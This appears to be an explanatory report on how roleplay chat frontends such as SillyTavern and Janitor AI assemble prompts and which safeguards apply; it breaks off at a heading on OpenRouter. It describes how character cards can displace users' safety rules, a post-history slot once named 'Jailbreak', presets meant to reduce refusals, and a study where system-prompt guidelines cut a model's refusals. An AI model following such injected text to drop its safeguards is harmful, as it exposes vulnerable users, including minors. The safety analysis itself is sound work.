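# Safety practices in roleplay chat frontends that run on open and API language models

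## What roleplay frontends are and who runs each part

A roleplay frontend is a program or website where a person chats with an invented character, such as a starship captain or a jealous boyfriend, and a language model writes the character's lines. The chat usually reads like a story that two people take turns writing. The frontend stores the characters, shows the conversation and sends text to a backend, which is the model and the server it runs on. Often another company built the model, and the user picked it from a long list. Several parties, who may not know of one another, therefore shape each reply, and each controls different safeguards.

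### From a message to a reply

The character is usually written by another user, who fills in a character card, a shareable file or record with a description, a scenario, a greeting and sometimes instructions to the model. The documentation of SillyTavern, a free frontend that people install on their own computers, defines a card as "a collection of prompts that set the behavior of the LLM" (large language model). A card can contain very little. Character.AI, a website and app with about 18 million user-made characters, requires only a name and a greeting, according to *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026). *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) reports that in a large sample of the site's characters, only a third had a long description and 4% a full definition. For the rest, the model has to generate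 the character from a few lines and what it learned in training.

When the user sends a message, the frontend puts together one long text. It normally starts with general instructions, called the main prompt or system prompt, followed by the card, the conversation so far and the new message. Some frontends add post-history instructions at the end. The model processes this text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its context window limits how many it can process for one reply. *Sukino's Findings*, a hobbyist's index of roleplay guides, explains to beginners that the model can draw only on its training data and what is in the context. It has no memory of other chats, and as a conversation grows, the oldest messages drop out.

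The frontend then sends the text to the backend through an API (a channel by which one program uses another), along with a key that identifies the account to charge. The request may pass through a router first. OpenRouter, the router that many roleplay users choose, offered more than 300 models from over 60 providers in 2025, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025). A router runs no models itself. It forwards the request to a host, the company whose machines run the model, and the reply comes back along the same path. The maker of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, decides who may host it. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its host can be any firm with the hardware, or the user.

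Up to six parties shape one reply: the card author, the frontend developer, the router, the host, the model maker and the user. Each has different ways to make the reply safer. The model maker can apply refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. A host or router can close an account or run a safety classifier, a separate model that labels or blocks harmful input or output. A website that lists characters can take cards down and use age assurance, which means checking or estimating whether a user is an adult. Another party can easily undo some of these measures. Anyone who holds a model's weights can train it further, and the result, called a fine-tune, may write livelier fiction and refuse less. Wei, Zhang and Tyson observe in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* that many roleplay websites run such fine-tunes, made to keep characters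 consistent and allow less restricted dialogue.

Kieserman and colleagues read 2,078 Reddit posts from Character.AI communities and found no clear consensus among users on whether the platform, the character's creator or the person chatting was at fault for an unwanted output.

### Three set-ups

How much each party can do depends on who chose the model and whose machine it runs on. Three set-ups account for most cases.

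In set-up A, a hosted platform chooses the model and runs it, or pays someone else to run it. Character.AI is the best-known example. The user sees a character and a text box, and the platform can change the model without the user's consent. Landymore (2026), drawing on the company's bankruptcy filings, reported in *Other AI Companies Should Be Very Afraid of What Just Happened* that Character.AI moved its users to cheaper models under financial pressure. Character.AI belongs in set-up A whether or not it trained a given model itself, because the company, not the user, chooses the model.

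In set-up B, the platform still stores the characters and chats, but the user connects a model through their own account. This is usually called "bring your own key". Janitor AI supports both set-ups. It offers a free in-house model (set-up A) and, as Plisio's *Janitor AI Explained* notes, is unusually open to outside APIs. Users tend to call any such outside connection a "proxy". *Kounaisha's Ultimate OpenRouter Proxy Guide*, for example, uses the word for a personal OpenRouter key. Strictly speaking, though, a reverse proxy is a server that forwards requests to a provider with keys that the user never sees.

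In set-up C, everything runs on the user's own computer. A typical pairing is SillyTavern as the frontend and KoboldCPP, a free program that runs open-weight models, as the backend. For this set-up, SillyTavern's developers recommend a fairly recent NVIDIA graphics card with at least 6 gigabytes of memory, which many gaming computers have.

| | Set-up A | Set-up B | Set-up C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Character.AI | Janitor AI with the user's OpenRouter key | SillyTavern with KoboldCPP |
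| Who stores cards and chats | Platform | Platform | User |
| Who picks the model | Platform | User | User |
| Who runs the model | Platform, or a host it pays | Host, on the user's account | User |
| Who pays for replies | Platform, which may sell subscriptions or ads | User, unless the provider has a free tier | User, in hardware and electricity |
| Who else receives the text | Platform and any host | Platform, host and any router | Nobody, unless an add-on sends it out |

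A very common arrangement falls between the last two columns. It connects SillyTavern, which is only an interface, to a remote model. Users' cards and chats sit on their own disks, as in set-up C, but every request goes to an outside host, as in set-up B. Any safeguards the provider applies work as they do in set-up B. As in set-up C, there is no platform to do things such as take down a card or check a user's age.

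Set-up A is expensive to run. Landymore reports that Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, or about $7 million a month, and that its revenue in August was $5.3 million. In October the company filed for bankruptcy protection, and in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) it told users that the platform would keep running while it looked for a buyer and would close if it didn't find one. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names the winner as Smirks and Pangs, an acquisition company that bid just over $32 million for the platform, the brand and the AI models. Faisal reports in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026) that the deal still needed court approval at a hearing on 7 and 8 December. In set-up B, the platform avoids most of the computing expense because users pay for their own replies.

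### Where the tools came from

People acted out scenes in text on LiveJournal, Reddit and Discord long before language models began playing one of the parts. Kieserman and colleagues place the new roleplay websites in that tradition of fan fiction and improvised roleplay. An early success was *AI Dungeon*, a 2019 text adventure in which a model narrated the outcome of whatever the player typed. Its players later came into conflict with its developer over content filters. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021 and brought character chat to a mass audience. The site filters sexual content. Kieserman and colleagues found that some users complained of characters escalating sex or violence against the user's wishes, while many thought there was too little of either.

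Hobbyists meanwhile built tools that no company controlled. SillyTavern began in February 2023 as a fork of an earlier frontend, TavernAI, which means that new developers copied the published code and developed it separately. It now has more than 300 contributors, is free and does not accept donations for the project itself. Janitor AI started as a business that ran on other companies' models. According to Plisio, a vendor's blog and a weak source, OpenAI cut Janitor AI off in July 2023, and its founder responded by renting graphics processors and building the in-house model that the site still offers. Another frontend, OpenCharacter, is according to its own description an open-source recreation of "the old c.ai site".

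### How many people use them

Wei and colleagues used monthly visit counts from toolify.ai, a directory of AI websites, to list popular platforms for a safety study.

| Platform | Monthly visits |
|---|---|
| Character.AI | over 100 million |
| Janitor AI | 102.8 million |
| SpicyChat | 34.4 million |
| PolyBuzz | 19.1 million |
| LoveScape | 17.2 million |
| CrushOn.AI | 16.2 million |
| Chub AI | 10.6 million |
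| Joyland | 6.4 million |
| Talkie AI | 4.9 million |
| GirlfriendGPT | 4.7 million |
| NSFWLover | 1.4 million |
| Dream Companion | 1.2 million |
| rprp.ai | 800,000 |
| Dopple.ai | 800,000 |
| CraveU AI | 772,000 |
| Botify AI | 508,000 |

The fifteen platforms ranked below Character.AI get some 222 million visits a month in total, and Janitor AI accounts for nearly half of them. A person who visits every evening is counted thirty times. The figures also exclude phone app use, which may be a large omission for this kind of product. In August 2023 Similarweb, a traffic measurement firm, counted 4.2 million monthly users of Character.AI's apps and about 6 million of ChatGPT's, a far smaller gap than the one between the two websites. The best-known count of people is the *New York Times*'s figure for October 2024, which Lee and Joseph cite. It put Character.AI at over 20 million monthly users,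 who spent more than an hour a day there on average. SillyTavern does not appear in these rankings because it is not a website.

The OpenRouter study is the best evidence for set-up B and for local frontends connected to remote models. Staff of OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens. Roleplay made up about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models handled, followed by programming at 15 to 20%. Since open-weight models carried roughly a third of all traffic by late 2025, roleplay on these models made up about a sixth of all tokens on OpenRouter. Closed models' share of roleplay tokens fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% by late autumn, while the share of open models from outside China rose from 22% to 43%. That leaves around 15% for Chinese open models, up from 8%, but a caption in the same paper contradicts these figures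 by describing the two groups of open models as about even.

Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that roleplayers prefer open models because content filters constrain these models less. This is plausible, but the study cannot test it because it used only metadata, and low prices would also draw roleplayers to open models. Their cost analysis places roleplay among the high-volume, low-cost uses.

The 52% figure needs more caution than it usually gets. OpenRouter uses a Google text classifier to categorise a sample of about 0.25% of traffic, drawn from users who agreed to share data in return for a discount. Roleplayers who want privacy are unlikely to accept that offer, while those on a small budget may well do so, so the direction of the bias is hard to guess. The classifier reads at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. In roleplay, those will often be the main prompt or the start of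 the card, which is enough to recognise the genre but gives little indication of how the scene later developed. The paper counts adult content as roleplay, whereas the web version that Aubakirova and colleagues published lists it separately. Tokens are also a poor measure of how many people roleplay, because the frontend resends the whole conversation with each new message, and one long story can outweigh many short chats. The data exclude set-up C entirely. The paper acknowledges that small models are the ones people most often run at home, where no router can count them.

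Newer figures are less complete. In January 2026, OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* placed Janitor AI fifth, SillyTavern eleventh and Chub AI fifteenth among apps that let the company publish their usage. Its *Roleplay Rankings* from May placed Janitor AI first with 31.2 billion tokens, more than three times SillyTavern's 8.5 billion. OpenRouter does not state what period either list covers, so the proportions are more informative than the totals.

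By early December SillyTavern stood fifty-first in the daily ranking of apps. Roleplay may not have shrunk, because the rest of the traffic has grown rapidly. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates that the router now carries about 250 trillion tokens a month, over twice what the 2025 study covered in total. The choice of models has also changed. On OpenRouter's *SillyTavern* page, seven of the month's ten most used models come from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Xiaomi, and account for about 70% of the tokens in the top ten. Google's Gemini models take most of the remainder, and Claude Opus 5.5 comes tenth. These figures cover only SillyTavern, whose users are technically minded, and Janitor AI's much larger user base may choose differently.

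### What users want

Users mostly want stories, often dark ones. Kieserman and colleagues analysed 2,468 character descriptions on Character.AI and found two main uses. One was romantic or intimate roleplay in the style of romance novels, typically with a young, masculine, domineering character who has some power over the user, such as the mafia boss in the paper's title. The other was open-ended adventure in fantasy settings. Lee and Joseph studied character greetings and found that roughly one character in four belonged to an identifiable fandom. Recurring plots included toxic relationships, arranged marriages and experiments with gender expression. Both studies examined what character creators wrote, which is evidence of what people hoped for but not of how the chats went.

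Sexual content is part of the demand, though perhaps a smaller part than some platforms' names suggest. In the OpenRouter data, nearly 60% of roleplay tokens were labeled as roleplaying games and 15.4% as adult content. The true share of adult content is probably higher, because the classifier stops after 1,000 characters and misses scenes that turn explicit later. Wei and colleagues, who study the risks of these platforms, agree with users that a fictional world with only inoffensive characters "would lack depth".

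Hobbyists also cite privacy, freedom from censorship, control and cost. Sukino recommends only frontends that are open-source, private and uncensored and that keep data on the user's machine, and sums up the appeal of a local model as "uncensored, free, and private". Sukino also warns that online services can log what users write, block their requests or ban them. SillyTavern's developers want users to have as much control over their prompts as possible, even if that means a steep learning curve. Kounaisha recommends DeepSeek because OpenAI charges for its API.

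Character.AI's bankruptcy has strengthened the worry about privacy. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company's models, training data and users' private conversations were on offer for sale or licence. State attorneys general who oppose the sale say the data include chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

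No one set-up is best for all of these wishes. A local model gives the most privacy and control, but Sukino says that free and cheap online models now write better than anything an ordinary gaming computer can run. For the average user, Sukino says, a local model is worth the trouble only if privacy comes first or rate limits have become unbearable. Many enthusiasts who could run everything on their own computers therefore send their stories to somebody else's server.

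## How a frontend builds the instructions the model receives

A frontend sends the model the main prompt, the card and the conversation, and it can add a description of the role the user is playing and background about the fictional world. A developer, platform or user who wants the model to follow a safety rule usually has to get that rule into this text and keep it there.

SillyTavern is a convenient frontend to examine because its documentation covers each part of the request and its users can read the finished version. SillyTavern's *Prompts* lists four ways to view it, including an icon on each reply and the log in the terminal window. The program sends much the same content in either of two formats. A chat-completion request is a list of messages, each with a role attached: system for instructions, user for the person, and assistant for the model. A text-completion request is a single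 text that the model continues.

### The parts of a request

The main prompt normally comes first. SillyTavern's default is a single sentence: "Write {{char}}'s next reply in a fictional chat between {{char}} and {{user}}." The frontend replaces the words in braces with the names of the character and of the user's role. The sentence contains no safety instructions, such as rules about age, self-harm or illegal content, or about when to step out of character. It also describes the chat as fictional, so if a user types that they don't want to live any more, the model receives this as part of a story and has to infer from context that a real person may mean it.

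Users can write a different main prompt, and the documentation offers samples. One describes "an anime roleplay generation model for users aged 13 to 17" and asks for age-appropriate responses. According to the same page, models follow instructions about what to do more easily than instructions about what to avoid. This is a problem for safety rules, many of which are prohibitions.

The card supplies the character's name, description, personality and scenario. SillyTavern's *Character Design* calls these "permanent tokens" because the frontend sends them with every request. A description is free text and can run to 200 tokens or 2,000. An author can use it to state facts, such as that a captain is 34 and hates the sea, or to give instructions, such as that the captain must always answer in rhyme. The frontend treats both alike. Cards can also contain sample dialogue, which stays in the prompt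 only while there is room for it.

The persona is the user's counterpart to the card. It has a name, a picture and an optional description of whoever the user is playing. The frontend sends the description with every request, and JanitorAI's help pages recommend keeping it to about 500 tokens or fewer. A persona may state an age, but the model can't determine whether "Mia, 25" describes the user or a character she invented.

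Lorebooks, which SillyTavern also calls World Info, supply background when it becomes relevant. Each entry has keywords and a text. Before each reply, the program searches the latest messages (two by default) and adds the text of any entry whose keyword it finds. In an example from SillyTavern's *World Info*, a message that mentions a cow called Bessie adds an entry about her friend Rufus. The name Rufus in that entry then adds another, which explains that he is a dog. Entries can also be permanent, appear at random or stay inactive until the chat reaches a certain length. By default, they can together fill about a quarter of the context window.

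An entry can contain anything, including instructions. A user could write one that is triggered by the word "suicide" and instructs the model to drop the character and give the number of a crisis line. A card author could write one that changes the character's behaviour forty messages into a chat, after anyone trying out the card would probably have stopped. This makes reviewing cards harder for platforms that check them when users upload them.

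The conversation history usually takes up the most space. It begins with the card author's greeting, and then the user and the model take turns. The user can edit or delete any message, including the character's. SillyTavern's guide encourages this, telling users never to let the model "get away" with something they dislike, because the model treats earlier messages as a guide to how it should write. The character's messages in the history may therefore differ from what the model originally wrote.

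Post-history instructions come last. In a chat-completion request they normally have the system role, or the user role if the provider doesn't support system messages. In a text-completion request SillyTavern places them just before the final line. The slot is empty by default. Its name in older SillyTavern documentation was "Jailbreak", the usual word for text that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, which suggests that early users put such text there. Presets, the saved sets of prompts and settings that users share, often include text meant to reduce refusals.

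| Part | Who can write it | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Main prompt | Frontend developer (the default), user, card author | Every request |
| Card description, personality and scenario | Card author, or the user in their own copy | Every request |
| Persona | User | Every request |
| Lorebook entries | User, card author | When a keyword appears, or always |
| Sample dialogue | Card author | Until the history needs the space |
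| Conversation history | User and model, with a greeting by the card author | Until newer messages push it out |
| Post-history instructions | User, card author | Every request, if there are any |

The card author can write in every part of the prompt except the persona. Most users will never have met the author and may not have read the card. SillyTavern has a "Spoiler Free Mode" that hides a character's definition in the editor. This makes sense for a mystery story, but it also keeps the user from seeing the instructions in the definition.

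### How a card can displace a rule

The original card format had no separate fields for instructions to the model. Version 2 added one field for a main prompt and another for post-history instructions. Chatbot Manager's *V2 AI Character Cards, Additions to V1* (2025), an explainer for hobbyists, describes the main-prompt field as a way for the character to override what the user has set in the app. Its claim that the card "still respects your default" is true only if the card's author included a special placeholder, which the frontend replaces with the user's own text. Without the placeholder, the card's text replaces the user's.

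SillyTavern users can stop a character card from replacing their own instructions by turning off two options, "Prefer Char. Prompt" and "Prefer Char. Instructions". SillyTavern's *User Settings* describes these options, which make the program use the card's main prompt and post-history instructions where the card has them. Both are on in a new installation. For text-completion requests, SillyTavern's *Context Template* defines a single slot that holds either the user's system prompt or the card's. The program sends the model only the version it selects.

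Suppose the organiser of a school writing club sets the sample prompt for 13- to 17-year-olds as the main prompt. A pupil then imports a card whose main-prompt field asks only for long, literary replies. By default, the frontend replaces the organiser's text with the card's, so requests no longer include the fact that the readers are teenagers. This can happen even if the card's author meant no harm and didn't know about the organiser's prompt.

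Switching off both options stops a card from replacing the organiser's rule, but the card can still add its own instructions, because its description and any lorebook that comes with it still go out with every request. According to SillyCard, a website that explains card fields, the version 2 specification recommends adding a card's lorebook to the user's own rather than replacing the user's. A lorebook entry can go at the end of the request, below the user's latest message, with the system role. The model then receives text from the card under the same label as the organiser's rule. SillyTavern can show a dialogue box when a card comes with a lorebook, so the user at least knows there is one to read.

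Some frontends give card authors even more control. Luker accepts SillyTavern's cards, and Luker's *Character Card Basics* explains that a card can carry entire presets. When the user opens a chat, Luker applies the card's default preset. A card can also recommend personas, the one part that SillyTavern leaves to the user. As Luker's developers point out, including presets is convenient because card authors no longer have to ask people to import them by hand. The card's presets don't overwrite the user's saved ones, but while the chat is open, the card's preset may replace a cautious one that the user wrote carefully.

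Even when a rule reaches the model, text later in the prompt can override it. According to SillyTavern's documentation, the model usually gives post-history instructions a higher priority than the main prompt, and lorebook entries have more impact the closer they are to the end. This is the developers' practical advice, not the result of a controlled test, and the effect surely varies by model. The older documentation warned that instructions placed this late could make smaller models write worse. Even so, anyone writing a safety rule for a roleplay would do better to put it at the end than at the beginning.

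The chat history also weakens the main prompt's effect. According to SillyTavern's guide, changing the main prompt does little once a conversation is under way, because the model treats it as something from the distant past that later events have updated, and takes the existing messages as examples of how to follow it. If a scene has been getting steadily more violent for an hour, a rule against violence at the top of the request might be followed by twenty messages that break it. The guide suggests correcting the old messages, placing the new instruction near the end, or starting a new chat.

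A hosted platform whose own server assembles the request can do more to protect its rules than SillyTavern's developers can. It can place a rule after everything that users and card authors have written and prevent them from replacing it. SillyTavern's *Prompt Manager* lets users edit, reorder or switch off the default prompts, and because the code is open, anyone could remove a rule that the developers tried to lock in place. Filters that a provider applies to the finished request are less exposed to such changes, since a card can't overwrite them.

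### What drops out of an 8,192-token window

Position matters only for text that is still in the request. A context window of 8,192 tokens is a realistic example. It is SillyTavern's default for text-completion models, and JanitorAI's help pages give 8,000 to 9,000 tokens as the limit of the site's own model. SillyTavern's *Advanced Formatting* gives a rule of thumb of about three or four characters per token, so the window holds roughly 25,000 to 33,000 characters. A typical request might divide the window as follows.

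| Part | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Main prompt | 30 |
| Card | 1,200 |
| Persona | 150 |
| Lorebook entries | 600 |
| Post-history instructions | 100 |
| Space reserved for the reply | 400 |
| Left for the conversation | 5,712 |
| **Total** | **8,192** |

According to SillyTavern's guide to character design, a decent reply is 200 to 300 tokens long. If every message has 250 tokens, the 5,712 tokens can hold 22 messages, 11 from each side. The user's newest message is then about 3% of what the model receives.

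Suppose a user replies to the character's greeting and mentions that she is fifteen. The greeting is message 1 and her reply is message 2. If she and the character keep taking turns, her twelfth message is number 24 in the chat, and when she sends it, the frontend has room only for messages 3 to 24. Unless someone has mentioned her age again, the model no longer receives it. If she sends a message every two minutes, this happens in less than half an hour.

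The same arithmetic applies to a message in which a user mentions suicidal thoughts. Eleven turns later, that message is no longer in the request. The model may keep writing gently for a while because it imitates the gentle messages that remain, but it no longer has the message that explains why. If the plot then turns to a character's death, nothing in the request marks the subject as dangerous for this user. The user can still scroll up and read the message, so they have every reason to think the character knows about it.

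The card's 1,200 tokens, meanwhile, stay in every request, so the model still receives a stranger's description of a fictional sea captain after it stops receiving what the user wrote about herself.

The figure of 22 messages depends on the assumptions, and some of them make a large difference.

| Change to the example | Messages that fit |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| User's messages average 50 tokens instead of 250 | 38 |
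| Lorebook entries use 2,000 tokens instead of 600 | 17 |
| Window of 16,384 tokens | 55 |
| Window of 4,095 tokens | 6 |

The smallest window is SillyTavern's initial setting for chat-completion models, and most people who write long stories presumably raise it. Many current models can read far more than 16,384 tokens, but the frontend sends only as much as its settings allow. Users who bring their own key have a reason to keep the limit low, because they usually pay by the token unless they choose a free model. JanitorAI's *The Absolute Beginner's Guide to Using a Proxy with Janitor Part One* also advises that most models work best at 16,384, since a higher limit can make them slower and more forgetful. A bigger window keeps a disclosure in the request for longer, but one sentence from fifty messages ago may still have no effect on the model's reply.

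### What summaries and memory features change

A frontend can carry old information forward in a summary. SillyTavern comes with an add-on that prompts a model to condense the story so far. This can be the same model that writes the character. The frontend then includes the summary in later requests. In the example, a 200-word summary would take up only about as much space as one message.

A summary may not preserve a user's disclosure of their age, though. The add-on's standard instruction is to summarize the most important facts and events in the story, and the user's real age isn't part of the story. A model condensing thirty messages about a shipwreck could reasonably leave the age out, or could mistake it for a plot detail and write that the heroine is fifteen. Each summary also builds on the one before, so every rewrite has to keep the fact. If each rewrite independently had a 90% chance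 of keeping it, the chance that it would remain after ten rewrites would be about 35%.

SillyTavern's *Summarize* comes with a warning that summaries "may lose some important details or contain hallucinations" and advice to check and correct them by hand. That is sensible for someone who cares about the plot, but a teenager in distress is unlikely to open a settings panel to check whether the summary still mentions her age.

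Other add-ons search the old messages for passages that resemble the latest ones and put them back into the request. This could recover a mention of suicidal thoughts if the conversation returned to a similar subject. It would be less likely to do so during a sword fight, when a careful writer might most want to remember it. According to SillyTavern's documentation, its own version "does not guarantee a better chatting experience or improved memory of any sort".

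Honcho, a memory add-on that works with SillyTavern, fits the example better because it can store facts about the user as well as the story. In one of its modes, the model can save a biographical detail to lasting memory and look it up later, so a stated age could remain available throughout the chat and after it. But the age can still be missing from a later reply if the model doesn't save it or doesn't look it up. When the add-on does work, it builds a lasting profile of the user, which may include their age and state of mind. People who chose a local frontend for its privacy may not want such a profile.

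The simplest and most dependable method is to put the user's real age in a permanent part of the request. Users could do this themselves in the persona or in a note near the end of the chat, but those who want to pass as adults won't. A hosted platform that already knew a user's age could add it to every request, using about a dozen tokens, without relying on the user or on any summary.

### Default settings in SillyTavern and Janitor AI

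Users can adjust all of this, at least in SillyTavern. If they never open the settings, the defaults determine what the model receives. SillyTavern and Janitor AI have very different defaults.

| | SillyTavern | Janitor AI |
|---|---|---|
| Default model | Whichever model a volunteer is running on AI Horde | JanitorLLM, the site's own model |
| Default instructions | One sentence, with no safety instruction | The setup guide has users leave the custom prompt blank |
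| Who may edit them | User; a card can replace the main prompt and post-history instructions | User, through "Advanced Prompts" |
| Can users connect outside models? | Yes, including models on their own computer | Yes, with a key and a web address |
| Safety options for content | None as such; users can make a list of words that triggers a new reply | None among the connection settings in the setup guide |

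A new copy of SillyTavern is set to use AI Horde, which SillyTavern's documentation describes as a "crowdsourced, distributed GPU cluster run entirely by volunteers". A newcomer who changes nothing therefore sends their first chat to a volunteer's computer. The default window, main prompt and card settings described above apply to that chat.

The word list belongs to a feature called auto-swipe, which is off by default. Once a user turns it on and fills in the list, the frontend discards any reply that contains enough of the listed words and requests another. This could serve as a crude content filter, but it matches words without regard to their meaning and checks only the character's replies. It would therefore miss a user's mention of suicide, and might discard a helpful reply that contained the word. The user can also turn it off, so it is of no use to a parent whose child can change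 the settings.

As a security measure, SillyTavern blocks images and other media from outside websites by default. Loading them could reveal a user's IP address to whoever runs the site.

Janitor AI starts users on its default model, JanitorLLM, which needs no setup, so newcomers have fewer decisions to make than in SillyTavern. More experienced users still have many of the same tools. Users can direct the model with system prompts, which the site calls Advanced Prompts, and use Scripts to add triggers, events and lorebooks to characters.

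Connecting an outside model takes a few minutes. JanitorAI's beginner's guide, last updated in December 2025, explains how to do it with a free OpenRouter account, which allows 50 free messages a day, or 1,000 once the user has bought $10 of credit. The user copies a key, a web address and the model's name into a form, then refreshes the page. The guide's reasons for switching include that some models write better, some have better memory and some are "less filtered".

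The guide then compares three free models. It calls a version of DeepSeek's V3 "softer and more agreeable", and warns that DeepSeek's R1 can be more intense, or even "mean", if the character calls for it. It recommends Microsoft's modified, tamer version of R1 for softer stories. The box for the model's name may therefore be the closest thing a Janitor AI user has to a safety setting. A user can switch models without changing the card, the persona or their instructions, but any restraint that came from JanitorLLM's training doesn't carry over to the new model.

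## Which of the model provider's safeguards still work in a frontend

A company that makes a language model can put safeguards in the model's weights, in the API or in its own consumer app, such as ChatGPT or Claude.ai. Someone who uses the same model through a frontend gets the safeguards in the weights and some of those in the API, but not the app's crisis banners, age prediction or parental controls.

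### Safeguards in the weights

A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, shape every reply, whichever program sent the request. Refusal training changes these weights, and so does training in how to answer people in distress. Anthropic rewards Claude during training for suitable answers about suicide and self-harm, using human preference data and examples that reflect the company's idea of Claude's character. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct anyone who expresses suicidal intent to professional help, such as the 988 line in the US or Samaritans in the UK, and describes this logic as "built into model behavior".

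Behaviour that a model learned in training should also appear when a frontend calls it through an API. The closest published evidence comes from tests that Anthropic ran on Claude without the system prompt used in Anthropic's own app. The table gives the share of suitable responses.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single message with a clear risk of suicide or self-harm | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
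| A conversation of several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| A real conversation from an older model, continued midway | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The last test most resembles roleplay. Anthropic had newer models continue conversations that users had shared as feedback, some of which older models had handled badly. A model tends to stay consistent with the earlier replies, as it would an hour into a story. Opus 4.5 did much better here than its predecessor, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. But the tests had no character card and no main prompt describing the chat as fiction. Anthropic also tested ambiguous messages, including fiction, but the near-perfect scores in the first row cover only messages where the risk was clear.

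Instructions can weaken a model's trained behaviour without changing its weights. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, added unsafe guidelines to the system prompt of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. The share of harmful requests it refused fell from 91.4% to 63.3%. In SillyTavern, the author of a character card can also write in the system prompt. Larger and newer models are probably less affected, but the experiment didn't test that.

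### Filters and monitoring in the API

A provider can also check requests and replies on its own servers, where a card can't interfere. But most of the filters that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral document do nothing until a developer turns them on.

Google's Gemini API has five adjustable filters, for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and attempts to bypass the filters. According to Google's *Safety settings*, developers can set each filter to block content with at least a low, medium or high probability of being unsafe. All five have been off by default since Gemini 2.5. Google reasons that the models are safe enough without them for most uses, and gives video game dialogue as a case where a developer might allow more content rated dangerous.

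The filters go by how likely content is to be unsafe, not how severe the harm would be. Google illustrates this with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might get a higher probability score, although the second describes something worse. In roleplay, a filter could therefore stop a tavern brawl and let through a quiet, plausible threat. None of the five categories covers self-harm. The nearest is "Dangerous", but it refers to content that promotes or enables dangerous activities, which doesn't describe a person writing that she wants to die.

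Some of Google's protections cannot be turned off, and they work the same way in SillyTavern as anywhere else. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* gives child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as examples of harms that every Gemini model guards against in all prompts and responses. For Google's cloud service, *Safety and content filters* lists fixed filters for child sexual abuse material and personally identifiable information.

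OpenAI offers its classifier as a free, separate service. A frontend can send it text to check, or request scores along with a reply. OpenAI's *Moderation* lists thirteen categories, three of them about self-harm. One covers content that promotes or depicts it, another covers instructions, and a third covers cases where "the speaker" expresses an intention to do it. A roleplay frontend needs to distinguish depiction from intention because a death in the plot and a user in danger call for different responses. But in a story the speaker may be a character, and the classifier can judge only from the text.

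Asking for moderation scores doesn't stop the model from answering. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, and warns that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. In the many frontends that display replies word by word, the scores arrive only when the reply is complete, after the user has read it.

OpenAI also automatically sorts requests to its GPT-5 models by risk, currently based on suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. An account that repeatedly reaches a high risk level gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the account's access. A similar system for hacking can suspend a whole organisation's access if the developer hasn't given each user an identifier, which OpenAI recommends but doesn't require. With "bring your own key", the account usually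 belongs to the person chatting, so that person receives the warning. When a platform pays for everyone, all users could lose access because of one user's behaviour.

According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), when a classifier detects a likely violation, the company can add instructions to Claude's system prompt in real time to steer the reply. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop Claude from responding. The examples are spam and malware, and Anthropic doesn't mention roleplay. The technique would suit a frontend well, because Anthropic adds the instructions after the card's author and the user can no longer change the request. SillyTavern's prompt viewer wouldn't show them, since it displays only what the frontend sent.

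Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* offers additional real-time filters free to developers who write to request them. Passing user identifiers to Anthropic is also optional. Child safety is an exception. Anthropic trains its models to refuse requests that sexualise or endanger minors, monitors for such requests across its services, and reports apparent abuse material to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Anthropic otherwise describes safety as a shared responsibility and its own features as "not failsafe".

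Mistral, a French AI company, lets a frontend attach moderation rules to each request. Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing* describes eleven categories, including self-harm, which covers statements of intent. The frontend's developer sets a threshold for each category. The rules check only the model's input, so they would miss a cruel reply to an innocent message. Another category covers attempts to get around a model's safety guidelines, and its listed techniques include role-playing scenarios. A roleplay frontend that switched on every category could therefore block ordinary stories.

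When Mistral AI launched its moderation classifier as a service, it said that the classifier also moderated its consumer app, Le Chat (*Mistral Moderation API*, 2024). Mistral chose to turn the classifier on in Le Chat, but a frontend's developer decides whether to use it in the frontend. Mistral is unusually open about the classifier's errors. On its internal tests, precision ranges from 0.8 to 1.0 and recall from 0.7 to 1.0, depending on the category. At the bottom of those ranges, one flag in five is a false alarm and the classifier misses three harmful texts in ten.

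| Provider | Works without the frontend's help | Frontend has to request it | Does the optional part cover self-harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Fixed protections, including child safety | Five adjustable filters | No |
| OpenAI | Account checks for biology, chemistry and hacking | Moderation scores | Yes, in three categories |
| Anthropic | Classifiers, account monitoring, child-safety measures | Additional safety filters | Anthropic gives no list of categories |
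| Mistral | None in its guardrails guide | Moderation rules and scores | Yes |

A frontend with a self-harm filter on still has to handle the result sensibly. Mistral's rules reject a violating request with an error. That may be right for a request for bomb-making instructions, but a user who has just written that she wants to die would see an error message instead of a reply. A better design would use the score to display a helpline and let the model answer. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* also recommends that developers make users register and that a person monitor their reports of problems. A hosted platform can do both, but SillyTavern's volunteers have no accounts to register and cannot see anyone's chats.

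### What OpenRouter adds and passes on

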